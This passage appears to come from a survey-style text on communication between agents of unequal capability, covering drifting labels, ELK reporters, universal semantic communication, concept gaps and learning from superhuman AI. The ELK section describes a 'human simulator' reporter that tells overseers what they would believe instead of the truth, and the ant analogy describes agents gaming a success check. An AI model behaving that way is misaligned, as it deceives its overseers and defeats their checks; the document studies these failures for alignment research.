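Labels can also become reversed without any sudden change in the readings. Suppose the listener sees temperature and humidity, each measured relative to its average, and the days fall into two equal, tight groups. In week 0, the sender calls the group at (1, 0) "warm" and the group at (−1, 0) "not warm". Each week both groups turn 10° around the centre, like the two ends of a compass needle.

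The listener separates the groups with a straight line, placed as far as possible from both. When the groups turn, the old line still separates them with 98% of the full margin, so every pseudo-label agrees with the previous week's interpretation. The listener then turns the line by 10° to restore the full margin. The table shows what happens to the group that started as "warm".

| Week | Temperature, humidity | Listener's label | Sender's word if it follows the group | Sender's word if it means above-average temperature |
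|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | "warm" | "warm" | "warm" |
| 6 | 0.50, 0.87 | "warm" | "warm" | "warm" |
| 8 | 0.17, 0.98 | "warm" | "warm" | "warm" |
| 10 | −0.17, 0.98 | "warm" | "warm" | "not warm" |
| 18 | −1.00, 0.00 | "warm" | "warm" | "not warm" |

By week 18 the groups have changed places, and the readings look exactly as they did in week 0. The listener now calls the cold days "warm". This is correct if the sender's word has kept referring to the same group. But if the word has meant "above-average temperature" all along, the listener has been wrong about every day since week 10, and a listener who had never updated would be right.

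The second case breaks the theorem's assumption that the inputs with each label move only a short distance. Between weeks 8 and 10, the "warm" days jump from a humidity of 0.98 to −0.98, while the readings as a whole turn by only 20°. As He and colleagues point out, a learner with only unlabelled data can't measure the distance between labelled distributions.

Checking the final rule against the labels from week 0 wouldn't show whether it was correct, because a correct rule that had turned with the groups would also get all of them wrong. One reliable label from week 18 would be enough to tell. The rotating digits could produce the same problem if they kept turning, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, but the experiments stop at 60 degrees.

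### A sequence of reporters for a growing model

The same idea appears in a proposal for interpreting AI models as they become more capable. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to reveal information that it has but that people can't check. The center's *ELK prize results* describe the main proposals among the 197 entries and give a counterexample to each.

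In the contest's standard example, a model called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A second model, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter reads the predictor's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Activations provide much more than the outputs alone, because they may contain information that distinguishes situations with the same outputs, though in an unknown code.

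Two kinds of reporter can fit the training data. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They agree whenever people can judge the answer correctly, which is also when people can supply training labels. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, then asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Training that favours simple models may produce the human simulator, because a powerful predictor's internal code could be harder to translate than human beliefs are to predict.

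Several entrants proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter. Training would favour a small difference between each reporter and the last, instead of a simple final reporter. The argument for this has four steps:

1. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer, so the first reporter may be honest.
2. Replacing a direct translator with a human simulator adds at least some fixed amount of complexity.
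3. If the next predictor is similar enough to the last, adapting the translator takes less than that amount.
4. Honesty is then the cheaper choice at every step, even if the final translator is very complex.

Suppose a human simulator takes 1,000 lines of code and each new predictor requires 10 new lines in the translator. After 500 predictors, the translator has at least 5,000 lines, so a search for the shortest reporter for the final predictor would select the simulator. But a search for the smallest change at each step would add 10 lines to the translator rather than 1,000 for the simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve honesty.

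### A new way of predicting

The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which a predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world. It illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. One predictor might track individual cells, while another might track gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no natural halfway point between these methods, but a predictor can still move smoothly from the first to the second by averaging their predictions and slowly giving more weight to the second.

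When the glider method first appears, its weight might be only 1%, so the predictions hardly change. But the direct translator needs a new component to read the glider representation. If this component takes 3,000 lines and a human simulator takes 1,000, adding the simulator is the smaller change. The result is a mixed reporter, which translates information stored as cells and simulates human beliefs about information stored as gliders. As the glider method takes over, the simulator produces more of the answers.

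The digit experiment with mixed batches failed in a similar way. A small share of the images changed at each step, but each of those jumped by about 55 degrees. In both cases the overall change was gradual, but the new part was unlike anything the old interpretation covered.

One reply is that better intermediate predictors may exist. A predictor might simulate an important region cell by cell and the rest as gliders, which would require it to convert gliders into cells. The reporter could reuse this conversion and would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center answers that training might not produce the conversion, because using the same capacity for the glider method might improve the predictions more.

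Collecting new human answers whenever a new method appears would catch a reporter that gave nonsense for the new representation. But it wouldn't catch a human simulator, whose answers match an honest reporter's on every question that people can judge correctly.

One could also try to rule out abrupt changes directly by penalising a reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change the activations only slightly, but an honest reporter would have to reverse its answer.

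These counterexamples describe possible predictors but don't show that real training produces them. If new methods usually develop out of old ones, a sequence of reporters could stay honest for a long time. To know whether this is happening, researchers would need to look for new representations inside the predictor, since a method with a weight of 1% barely affects its outputs.

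## Reaching a goal with a more capable partner without a shared language

In the last two sections, the listener mostly had no way to test an interpretation. A listener with a goal can act on an interpretation and see whether it works. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked how much this helps someone who shares no language with their partner. They imagine the partner as an extraterrestrial who makes contact by radio.

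Juba and Sudan judge communication by whether the user gets what it wanted from the conversation. They don't require the user to learn what the partner's words mean, since the partner could consistently swap "left" and "right" throughout a conversation without the user noticing.

### A limited user and an unlimited server

The user is an efficient algorithm. It may toss coins, and its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. The partner, called the server, can compute anything. The user wants the answer to a yes/no question that is too hard for it, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a board of any size. The two exchange strings of bits, but the user doesn't know how to phrase the question or read the reply.

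Nobody can get help from a server that stays silent or sends random bits, so the theory considers only helpful servers. A server is helpful for a problem if some efficient user can get the right answer to every question from it with probability at least 2/3, whatever messages the server has received before. That user already speaks the server's language. Our user needs to know only that such a user could exist.

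The condition about earlier messages rules out some servers that change over time. Suppose a server tosses a secret coin each round and reverses its answer if the coin lands heads. Only someone who knew the tosses could use this server, so it doesn't count as helpful. The condition also means that our user's failed attempts can't spoil its later ones.

### Trying protocols and checking the answers

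The main theorem uses two ideas from complexity theory. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover can convince an efficient verifier of a true statement, while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

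A colour-blind verifier can test the claim that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether they changed places. A prover who can't see any difference has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

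Juba and Sudan's user works as follows:

1. List all possible interpreters. An interpreter is a program that turns a question into messages for the server and turns the server's replies into an answer.
2. Choose an interpreter, a time limit and a candidate answer, "yes" or "no".
3. Play the verifier in an interactive proof that the candidate answer is right. Whenever the verifier needs a reply from the prover, put a question to the server through the interpreter.
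4. Repeat the proof many times. If the verifier accepts in most of the repetitions, give the candidate answer. Otherwise, go on to the next combination.

Step 3 requires a PSPACE-complete problem, one into which the user can efficiently translate any other PSPACE problem. The Hex problem is PSPACE-complete. Working out a good prover's next reply is a PSPACE problem, so the user can turn it into a Hex question and ask the server.

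A wrong interpreter usually produces nonsense, which the verifier rejects. Even a hostile server is very unlikely to make the verifier accept a false answer. Once the user reaches an interpreter that works, the server's answers supply a valid proof. Juba and Sudan therefore prove that for every PSPACE-complete problem, a single user strategy succeeds with every helpful server. With any given server, the strategy's running time grows polynomially with the length of the question, but the polynomial depends on the server.

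They also prove a matching limit. If a problem lies outside PSPACE, every user fails with some helpful server, provided that the servers may use any efficiently translatable language. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the user is reliable with helpful servers and no server can mislead it. A computer could then find the user's answer by working out which server messages are most likely to make it finish. This takes only polynomial memory, so the problem would be in PSPACE.
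2. For a problem outside PSPACE, some server must therefore mislead the user on some question. Let ℓ be the length of the longest message the user sends in that conversation. Now build a server that treats messages of up to ℓ bits as the misleading server does, but gives real help to anyone whose messages start with ℓ + 1 zeros. This server is helpful, because a user who knows about the zeros gets correct answers, but it still misleads our user.

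A user who understands the server perfectly but doesn't trust it can also solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In this setting, lacking a common language limits which problems the user can solve no more than lacking trust does, though it can make the search much longer.

### Sensing

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the approach to goals of any kind, such as printing a document. They add an environment, meaning everything outside the user and the server, and a referee, which determines from the environment's state whether the user is reaching the goal. The server no longer needs more computing power than the user; a printer, for example, is useful because it can put ink on paper.

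The user can't always see what the referee sees. It relies on sensing, an idea that the researchers had introduced in a 2009 version of the theory. A sensing function computes a positive or negative verdict from what the user itself can observe. It has to meet two requirements:

- **Safety:** if the user is failing, a negative verdict follows within a limited time, unless the user has recovered by then.
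- **Viability:** with some strategy available to the user, the verdicts become positive within a limited time and stay positive.

Safety and viability are each trivial to achieve alone. Juba points out in *Compatibility among Diversity* that a function that always gives a positive verdict is viable but unsafe, and one that always gives a negative verdict is safe but not viable. In the Hex example, the interactive proof provides both properties.

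Goldreich and colleagues use two printers to show why feedback matters. One prints each bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite bit. No strategy works with both printers if the user can't see the paper, but a user who learns whether the last bit printed correctly can start by sending the intended bits unchanged and invert them after the first failure.

In general, the user follows one strategy until sensing returns a negative result, then moves to the next on its list. It ignores negative results at the start of each attempt, because the server may still be recovering from earlier messages. Goldreich and colleagues prove that the user reaches the goal this way with every server for which some listed strategy has safe and viable sensing. If sensing takes one round and the ith strategy on the list works, the user makes at most about 3i errors.

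For a goal that the user has to reach once and then stop, sensing is both necessary and sufficient. It isn't always necessary for a goal that repeats forever and allows a finite number of failures. Suppose a print job succeeds if the right page comes out, even if other pages come out too. With each job, the user can add one format to a list and send the document in every format on the list. After some point every job succeeds, even though the user never looks at the printer.

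### Why the search can be slow

Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password of ℓ bits. The server is helpful, because a user that knows the password can reach its goal. But for a user that doesn't know it, each failed attempt rules out only the password just tried.

If the password is ℓ random bits, the chance that the user finds it within m rounds is at most m/2^ℓ. After 2^(ℓ−1) rounds, the chance that the user has failed every round is still at least 50%. The expected number of errors is therefore at least 2^(ℓ−2), or about 262,000 for a 20-bit password. Goldreich and colleagues prove this bound for any goal that the user can't make progress on alone, if the referee judges every round. Similar passwords may occur in practice, since Juba notes that communication protocols may use "magic strings" at the start of a message to identify themselves.

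To search faster, the user needs some idea of what the server expects. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, assume that each side has beliefs about which protocols are natural. The server's designer has a population of users in mind, most of whom succeed quickly. The user picks protocols at random according to its own beliefs about that population.

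Suppose a share p of the designer's population succeeds, and no event differs in probability by more than d between the two populations. Each draw then succeeds with probability at least p − d, so the user needs at most 1/(p − d) draws on average. If p is 0.9 and d is 0.8, the two populations hardly overlap, but the user still needs at most ten draws on average, no matter how many protocols are possible. Juba and Sudan call the password server "narrow-minded" because it helps only the few users who know its password.

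Juba and Vempala prove that some shared belief of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that however the user draws protocols at random, the class contains a server with which each draw has at most an ε chance of working. If all failed attempts look alike, the user needs at least 1/(3ε) attempts to have an even chance of succeeding with the worst server. For 20-bit passwords, that is about 350,000 attempts. Juba's *Universal semantic communication* compares the search for shared beliefs to user interface design, where a designer has to anticipate what people will try.

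### The equivalence with online learning

The user can also search faster if the goal and the strategies are simple. In the one-round goals that Juba and Vempala study, the user receives a message and sends one reply, and the round succeeds or fails. Each strategy is a fixed function from messages to replies. The user knows a class of strategies and receives a verdict before its next reply. Sensing is as good as possible:

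- Some strategy U* in the class always receives positive verdicts.
- A failed round always produces a negative verdict, unless it is the last failure that will ever occur.

An online learner for the same class predicts the outputs of an unknown target function and is told only whether each prediction is correct. Its mistake bound m is the largest number of mistakes it can make on any sequence of inputs, for any target in the class. A learner is conservative if it changes only after a mistake. Any learner with a mistake bound can easily be made conservative.

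Juba and Vempala proved that a conservative learner with mistake bound m is a universal user that makes at most m + 1 errors. Conversely, a universal user that makes at most m errors is a learner with mistake bound m.

We can turn a learner into a user by treating U* as the target function, each incoming message as an input, and each verdict as the learner's feedback.

1. If the learner sends the same reply as U*, the verdict is positive. A negative verdict therefore means that the learner has made a real mistake about U*.
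2. A positive verdict is less informative, because the server may accept several replies to the same message. Suppose U* would have sent "A", the learner sends "B", and both work. A learner that concluded that the target's reply was "B" would wrongly rule out U*. A conservative learner draws no conclusion from positive verdicts, so they can't mislead it.
3. If we delete all the rounds with positive verdicts, the learner behaves in exactly the same way on the rest. In those it makes a mistake every time, so there can be at most m of them.
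4. Every failed round has a negative verdict, except possibly the last failure. The user therefore makes at most m + 1 errors.

**From a user to a learner.** Now suppose we have a universal user and want to learn an unknown function U from the class.

1. Invent a goal in which the environment chooses the inputs and a round succeeds exactly when the user replies with U's output. The server only passes on messages.
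2. Let the verdict be positive exactly when the reply is right. This sensing is safe, and it is viable because U itself always receives positive verdicts.
3. A universal user must reach this goal with at most m errors. Each error is a wrong prediction of U, so the user is a learner with mistake bound m.

Results about online learning therefore also apply to communication. Suppose each message is ten numbers, and the right reply is "yes" if a weighted sum of them reaches a cutoff. If the weights and the cutoff are whole numbers from −511 to 511, there are about 10³³ possible strategies. A user who tried them one by one could make about that many errors. Juba and Vempala give an efficient learner for this class whose mistake bound here is 1,100, up to a constant factor. This confirmed a conjecture by Goldreich and colleagues that restricting the strategies could make the overhead polynomial.

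The theorem also carries over a limitation of learning from verdicts, which is that the number of errors grows with the number of possible replies. For example, suppose messages and replies are both 20 bits long, and each bit of the right reply indicates whether some fixed selection of the message's bits contains an odd number of ones. Juba and Vempala prove that a user who gets only verdicts can be forced into about 524,000 errors.

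If each negative verdict also identifies one wrong bit, 400 errors are enough. The correct value of that bit is the opposite of what the user sent, which gives the user a new equation for the rule that determines it. Twenty independent equations determine each rule, and there are 20 rules. This slightly richer feedback reduces the number of errors more than a thousandfold.

### If the server's language changes

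The equivalence theorem assumes that a single strategy U* keeps working. Some servers whose language changes still satisfy this assumption. For instance, if every message carries a version number, one strategy can read the number and apply the matching rules. But that strategy has to contain the rules for every version, including future ones, so it may be much harder to learn.

Goldreich and colleagues also have a result for a server that eventually stops changing. If a user can reach a repeating goal with a server from any starting state, it still reaches the goal when a different server plays any finite number of rounds first, because the goal allows finitely many failures. The result does not limit the number of failures.

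Adding restarts to Juba and Vempala's theorem gives a limit. The argument is this reference's own inference, not a published result. Suppose the server's language changes k times without warning, which divides the conversation into k + 1 stretches. In each stretch, some strategy in the class works and sensing is as good as before. Each verdict concerns only the latest reply. The user knows the mistake bound m but not k.

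1. The user runs a conservative learner and counts the negative verdicts. When the count reaches m + 1, it starts a new copy of the learner and resets the count.
2. With a fixed language, a new copy can receive at most m negative verdicts. If it receives m + 1, the language must have changed during its run.
3. The runs don't overlap, so there are at most k restarts. Each run that ends in a restart has m + 1 negative verdicts, and the final run has at most m. The total is at most k(m + 1) + m.
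4. Each stretch may also contain one failure without a negative verdict, which adds up to k + 1 errors.

The user therefore makes at most (k + 1)(m + 2) − 1 errors. With no changes, this bound is m + 1, as in the original theorem. The table shows the bound for a class of 1,024 strategies, using the voting bounds from the section on verdict feedback.

| Possible replies | Mistake bound m | Errors with no changes | Errors with ten changes | Rounds between changes for an error rate of about 1% |
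|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 131 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 693 | 694 | 7,644 | 69,500 |

In general, no method can do much better. If the new language can be any language in the class, an adversary can make each stretch as hard as learning from scratch. If the stretches are also long enough, then by the second half of the equivalence theorem the adversary can force any deterministic user into (k + 1)m errors, where m is the best possible mistake bound.

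Like the fixed-share bound, this one guarantees nothing if the language changes a little every round.

A user who knows that each change is small can search for the new language among those close to the old one. Juba describes a computer network that changes its packet format, the layout of the small blocks in which data travel. Packets in the old format may then get lost, so the user's device looks for a short program, called a patch, that converts old packets into new ones. If the full protocol takes 1,000 bits to describe and the patch takes 10, the device has about 2^10, or 1,000, candidates to try instead of 2^1000.

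This still requires sensing, which the basic internet protocol doesn't provide because it never confirms that a packet has arrived. Juba's design gets this confirmation from TCP, which runs on top of the internet protocol and acknowledges received data. To check that it has decoded an incoming packet correctly, the device uses a short tag computed from the contents with a secret key. If patches and packet formats are simple enough, a wrong patch is very unlikely to produce a message that matches its tag. Even correct packets sometimes get lost, so one failure doesn't rule out a patch. Juba suggests treating the choice of patch as a bandit problem, in which the device balances trying new patches against using the best one so far.

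### Which goals a user can check

These results depend on the user being able to check its goal. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, distinguish a meta-goal, which is what the user wants, from a syntactic goal, which is what it can observe. A user may want a printer that will print every future document correctly, but can check only the documents printed so far. Juba and Sudan prove, under some technical conditions, that a user can reach a meta-goal with every helpful partner exactly when some checkable goal is sufficient for it.

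Interactive proofs let a user check answers that it could never have found alone, but only for precisely defined questions. Advice on how to run a country has no such proof, and its results may take years to appear. If each verdict arrives 1,000 rounds late, the delay alone may cause a user that relies on these verdicts to fail about 1,000 times before it abandons a bad strategy. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) concludes that the theory laid the foundation for later work on goal-oriented communication but can guide the design of only very simple systems, such as a server talking to a printer.

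### Helpful servers that deceive

Helpfulness is a strong assumption because it requires that the user can recover from every wrong guess. A server that locks permanently after three wrong passwords isn't helpful under these definitions, because no user can succeed once it has locked. The theory also gives every error the same weight. This is reasonable when a failure wastes a sheet of paper, but a user can't safely work through a list of strategies if trying one might cause irreversible damage.

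In another respect the assumption is weak, because a server can help one user and deceive another. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if a sensing function is strongly safe with every helpful server, it is essentially as safe with every server, including hostile ones. This follows from the trick with the leading zeros, which shows that for any hostile server there is a helpful one that behaves identically towards our user and helps only users who send longer messages.

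So a user who knows only that its partner is helpful to someone needs a check that even a lying partner couldn't fool. An interactive proof meets this standard, but the camera in the previous section's diamond example doesn't if the partner can alter the picture. Juba notes that when the goal is to obtain information, this requirement leads to cryptographic techniques.

### Success without understanding

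A user can reach its goal while understanding very little of the server's language. Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a foreign city. The tourist must be able to recognise the destination, because any reading of the directions would lead somewhere and the tourist could not otherwise tell that a reading was wrong. By trying different readings, the tourist can eventually find one that works. The tourist never learns words that don't come up in directions, and doesn't need them.

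Juba and Sudan likewise warned in 2007 that getting correct answers from a server doesn't mean the user has learned its language. This matters more when the language is changing. A conservative learner keeps its strategy as long as the verdicts are positive. If the server changes the meanings of words that don't affect the current goal, the user makes no errors and so gets no sign of the change. The user discovers it only on taking up a goal that depends on those words, and by then its knowledge of them may be many changes out of date.

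## What a less capable learner can take in

A very capable sender may use a rule that the listener couldn't follow even if it never changed. The rule may lie outside the class of rules the listener can represent, take more examples to learn than the listener can process, or depend on a concept the listener lacks.

### What each gap does to the error

Suppose temperatures are evenly spread and the sender says "warm" only between 0.4 and 0.8, because higher readings count as hot. If the listener considers only single thresholds, its best choice is 0.4, which is wrong on the hottest 20% of days no matter how much data it has. With drift of Δ = 0.0001, the agnostic window bound allows about 9 percentage points more error, for a total of about 29%. A listener that also considered rules with two limits could get the error down to about 3%.

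The listener's best rule can also change sharply when the sender's rule barely changes. Suppose the upper limit falls from 0.8 by 0.0001 a day. After 1,000 days it reaches 0.7, and a listener who says "warm" for every reading above 0.4 is wrong 30% of the time. A listener who never says "warm" is also wrong 30% of the time, and does better from the next day on. The best rule available to the listener therefore switches overnight from saying "warm" above 0.4 to never saying it. The switch changes the listener's word for 60% of readings and completely changes their account of what "warm" means, even though the sender changes the word for only 0.01% of readings and the listener's error rate hardly moves.

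Sometimes the listener has the right class but can't store or study enough data. Suppose the sender divides the scale into 101 narrow bands and alternates between the two words. This rule has 100 movable boundaries, so d = 100. If Δ is 0.000001, the best window is 10,000 readings and the error is about 2%. A listener who can store only 500 readings has an error of about 100/500, or 20%, even if the sender's rule stops moving. A listener who has time to study only one reading in 100 also has an error of about 20%, because the rule moves more between the readings they study. A listener can also have enough data but lack the computing power to use it, as with the pseudorandom sender.

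A missing concept can make some errors unavoidable. Suppose the sender's threshold is 0.5 on dry days and 0.7 on humid ones, half of all days are humid whatever the temperature, and the listener has no notion of humidity. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the sender's choice of word looks like a coin toss to the listener. These readings make up 20% of days, so any rule based on temperature alone, however complex, is wrong at least 10% of the time. The listener may also see drift where there is none. If the share of humid days rises from 10% to 90%, the listener's best threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7, although the sender's rule has stayed the same.

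### Prerequisites and the speed of teaching

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models how a teacher can supply missing concepts. The learner starts with some concepts, called axioms, and fixed rules for which concepts unlock others. For example, a child who can count may be ready for addition, but may need both addition and arrays (objects laid out in rows and columns) to understand multiplication.

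The learner's understanding horizon is the set of all concepts it can eventually reach from its axioms. No lessons can teach it a concept outside that set. Taşkesen gives the example of someone blind from birth, who can learn the wavelengths of purple light and which objects people call purple, but not what purple looks like.

In each round of teaching, the teacher sends a signal about one concept. If the learner has the prerequisites, it acquires the concept. If not, it receives a blank, however the teacher words the signal. The learner doesn't know at first which concept is the teacher's target. Teaching is complete when the learner has acquired the target and knows it is the target.

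Let L be the smallest number of new concepts that the learner must acquire to reach the target, counting the target itself. Let H be the learner's initial uncertainty about the target, in bits, and let C be the most information that one round can ever give the learner. The main theorem is a lower limit on teaching time:

expected number of rounds ≥ the larger of E[L] and H/C.

Here E[L] is the average of L over the possible targets. The proof has two parts. Each round adds at most one concept, so teaching takes at least L rounds. Each round also removes at most C bits of uncertainty on average, so identifying the target takes at least H/C rounds. Taşkesen doesn't add the two limits together, because a lesson on a prerequisite can also give a clue about the target.

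In one of Taşkesen's examples, the learner must acquire a concept b before it can learn any of four equally likely targets, so L is 2 and H is 2 bits. There are five possible signals, so C is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the theorem gives a minimum of two rounds. Two rounds are enough if the teacher explains b and then the target. If the teacher names the target first, the learner receives a blank whichever target it is and learns nothing.

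Prerequisites are the main obstacle in this model. If every target has its own signal, H/C is at most 1. A teacher who knows the learner's prerequisites and has a signal for every concept can always finish within L + 1 rounds.

Teaching always fails with fewer than L rounds. Suppose 20 learners know what the target is and each need ten lessons to reach it, but the teacher has time for only 100 lessons. If the teacher gives everyone five lessons, nobody will reach the target. Giving ten of the learners ten lessons each could get those ten there.

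Learners with different prerequisites also need different courses. Suppose one child can understand arrays only after addition, and another can understand addition only after arrays. Each needs three lessons to reach multiplication. A shared course needs four, because one child can't follow the first lesson. It could teach addition, arrays, addition again and then multiplication.

Taşkesen proves that the number of shared lessons can be much higher. For any k and L of at least 2, there are k learners who each need L personal lessons but who together need k(L − 1) + 1 shared ones. Each learner has a chain of L − 1 prerequisites that is useless to the others, and only the final lesson is useful to everyone. Ten learners who need five lessons each would need a shared course of 41. With a separate tutor for each learner, all ten could finish in the time of five lessons, while a single tutor teaching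 them one after another would need 50. The theorem shows that such groups can exist, but real audiences may have far more in common.

The model leaves out forgetting and analogy. It also assumes that the learner can't save a signal for later, whereas a student can copy down a formula and understand it months afterwards. Taşkesen notes that saving signals could make teaching faster.

### Learning from superhuman game players

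In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding test of machine learning. A program passes if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they can do things they could not do before.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried something close to this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and now plays better than any person. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected, and looked for directions in the network's activations that separated the two. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and filtered the candidates in two steps:

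1. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept if this version then played better in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then tried to find the best moves in puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

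| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, though the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues warn that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from practice.

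One concept involved provoking a weakness and exploiting it much later. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to tempt a pawn forward, then retreated the bishop. With the pawn on its new square, it was worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Been Kim, one of the researchers, explains in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) that players count a queen as 9 points and a bishop and a knight together as 6, and normally make such a trade only for an immediate gain. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Kim adds that there were other concepts that none of the players learned.

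In Taşkesen's terms, the grandmasters already had nearly all the prerequisites. They knew about pawn weaknesses and queen sacrifices, and had to learn when to combine them. The study is good evidence that an expert can take a short step beyond current human knowledge from a few examples, but it doesn't show how many such steps people could take.

Studies of Go cover many more players. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program of the same kind became available in early 2017. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of human moves had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points, with larger gains among younger players. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the free program, didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the program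 caused the other players' improvement.

Some of this may be imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as such programs, and suggests that players copy them. A player who has memorised a better opening will make better moves without knowing why they are better. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the burst of change in openings in 2018 was brief and modest by historical standards.

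### Proofs that people can check but not yet follow

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, but nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers (*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, 2026). McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

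The proof is difficult partly because it is so long. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Alpöge himself has said that much of it may be unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A 265-page guide has since appeared, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Until someone extracts the main ideas, it will be hard to tell whether the proof also uses concepts that mathematicians lack.

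Experts have been able to follow other AI proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but has most of the same consequences. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that number theorists had worked through the proof. It introduced no new concepts and combined known ideas in an unexpected way. Two of the mathematicians working to understand it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of its techniques, so they had little background left to learn. OpenAI's other results have been harder to follow, and *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the 722 preprints unreadable.

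People can also do some of the simplifying. In August 2026 Claude proved that more than 66% of the points covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where they should if the hypothesis is true. The previous proven share was about 42%. Claude had written about 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how mathematicians read and condensed the argument before it went into Lean.

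To pass Michie's test, mathematicians would have to use what they learned from these proofs to solve problems they could not solve before. It is too early to know whether they will.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code doesn't qualify. But the computer check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. The check works because people had already stated the hypothesis precisely, which makes it a checkable goal in the sense of the previous section.

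### Giving instructions without the right concepts

People can't state a goal precisely if they lack the concepts for it. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that this would make a superintelligent AI hard to instruct sensibly, even if it were willing to obey. Such a system would have options that no person has thought of and that human concepts fit badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that people can't imagine, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and asks what instructions the ants could have given them:

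- Humans who only do tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, never study disease. When an infection strikes, the colonies collapse.
- If killing anteaters is what satisfies the humans, they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. The ants could neither have foreseen this nor understand it afterwards.
- Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain a fungal infection to them.
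- Humans who may only act in ways that ants recognise can lead an infected ant away, but can't develop an antifungal.
- Humans who must leave the anthill unchanged, but are otherwise free, take over other planets to protect it. The ants can never spread into space if that would require a different kind of anthill.
- Humans who try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything set up a council, which argues about whether ants would like to travel close to the speed of light.

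Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council chose to maximise the ants' pleasure, that choice would reflect human ideas about what is good for ants more than what the ants want.

The ants might do better by judging results. They can't understand an antifungal, but they can presumably tell a thriving colony from a dying one, much as people can trust a Lean certificate without following the proof. But as the anteater farms show, a system can pass a check in ways that the people who wrote it would hate. Theorems avoid this problem because any valid proof will do, but few human goals are like that.

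Another objection is that people are not like ants. Perhaps a superintelligent AI would understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions, with enough effort and help. Conitzer replies that this requires nothing important to lie beyond what people can learn, and sees no reason to be confident of that. Conitzer's evidence is that after a century, people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But physicists use quantum theory to make accurate predictions and build devices, so an incomplete grasp can still be very useful.

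### What a cooperative sender can do

A sender who wants a human listener to keep up has more options than the humans have with Conitzer's ants. The ants can't learn, and the humans have mostly given up on teaching them.

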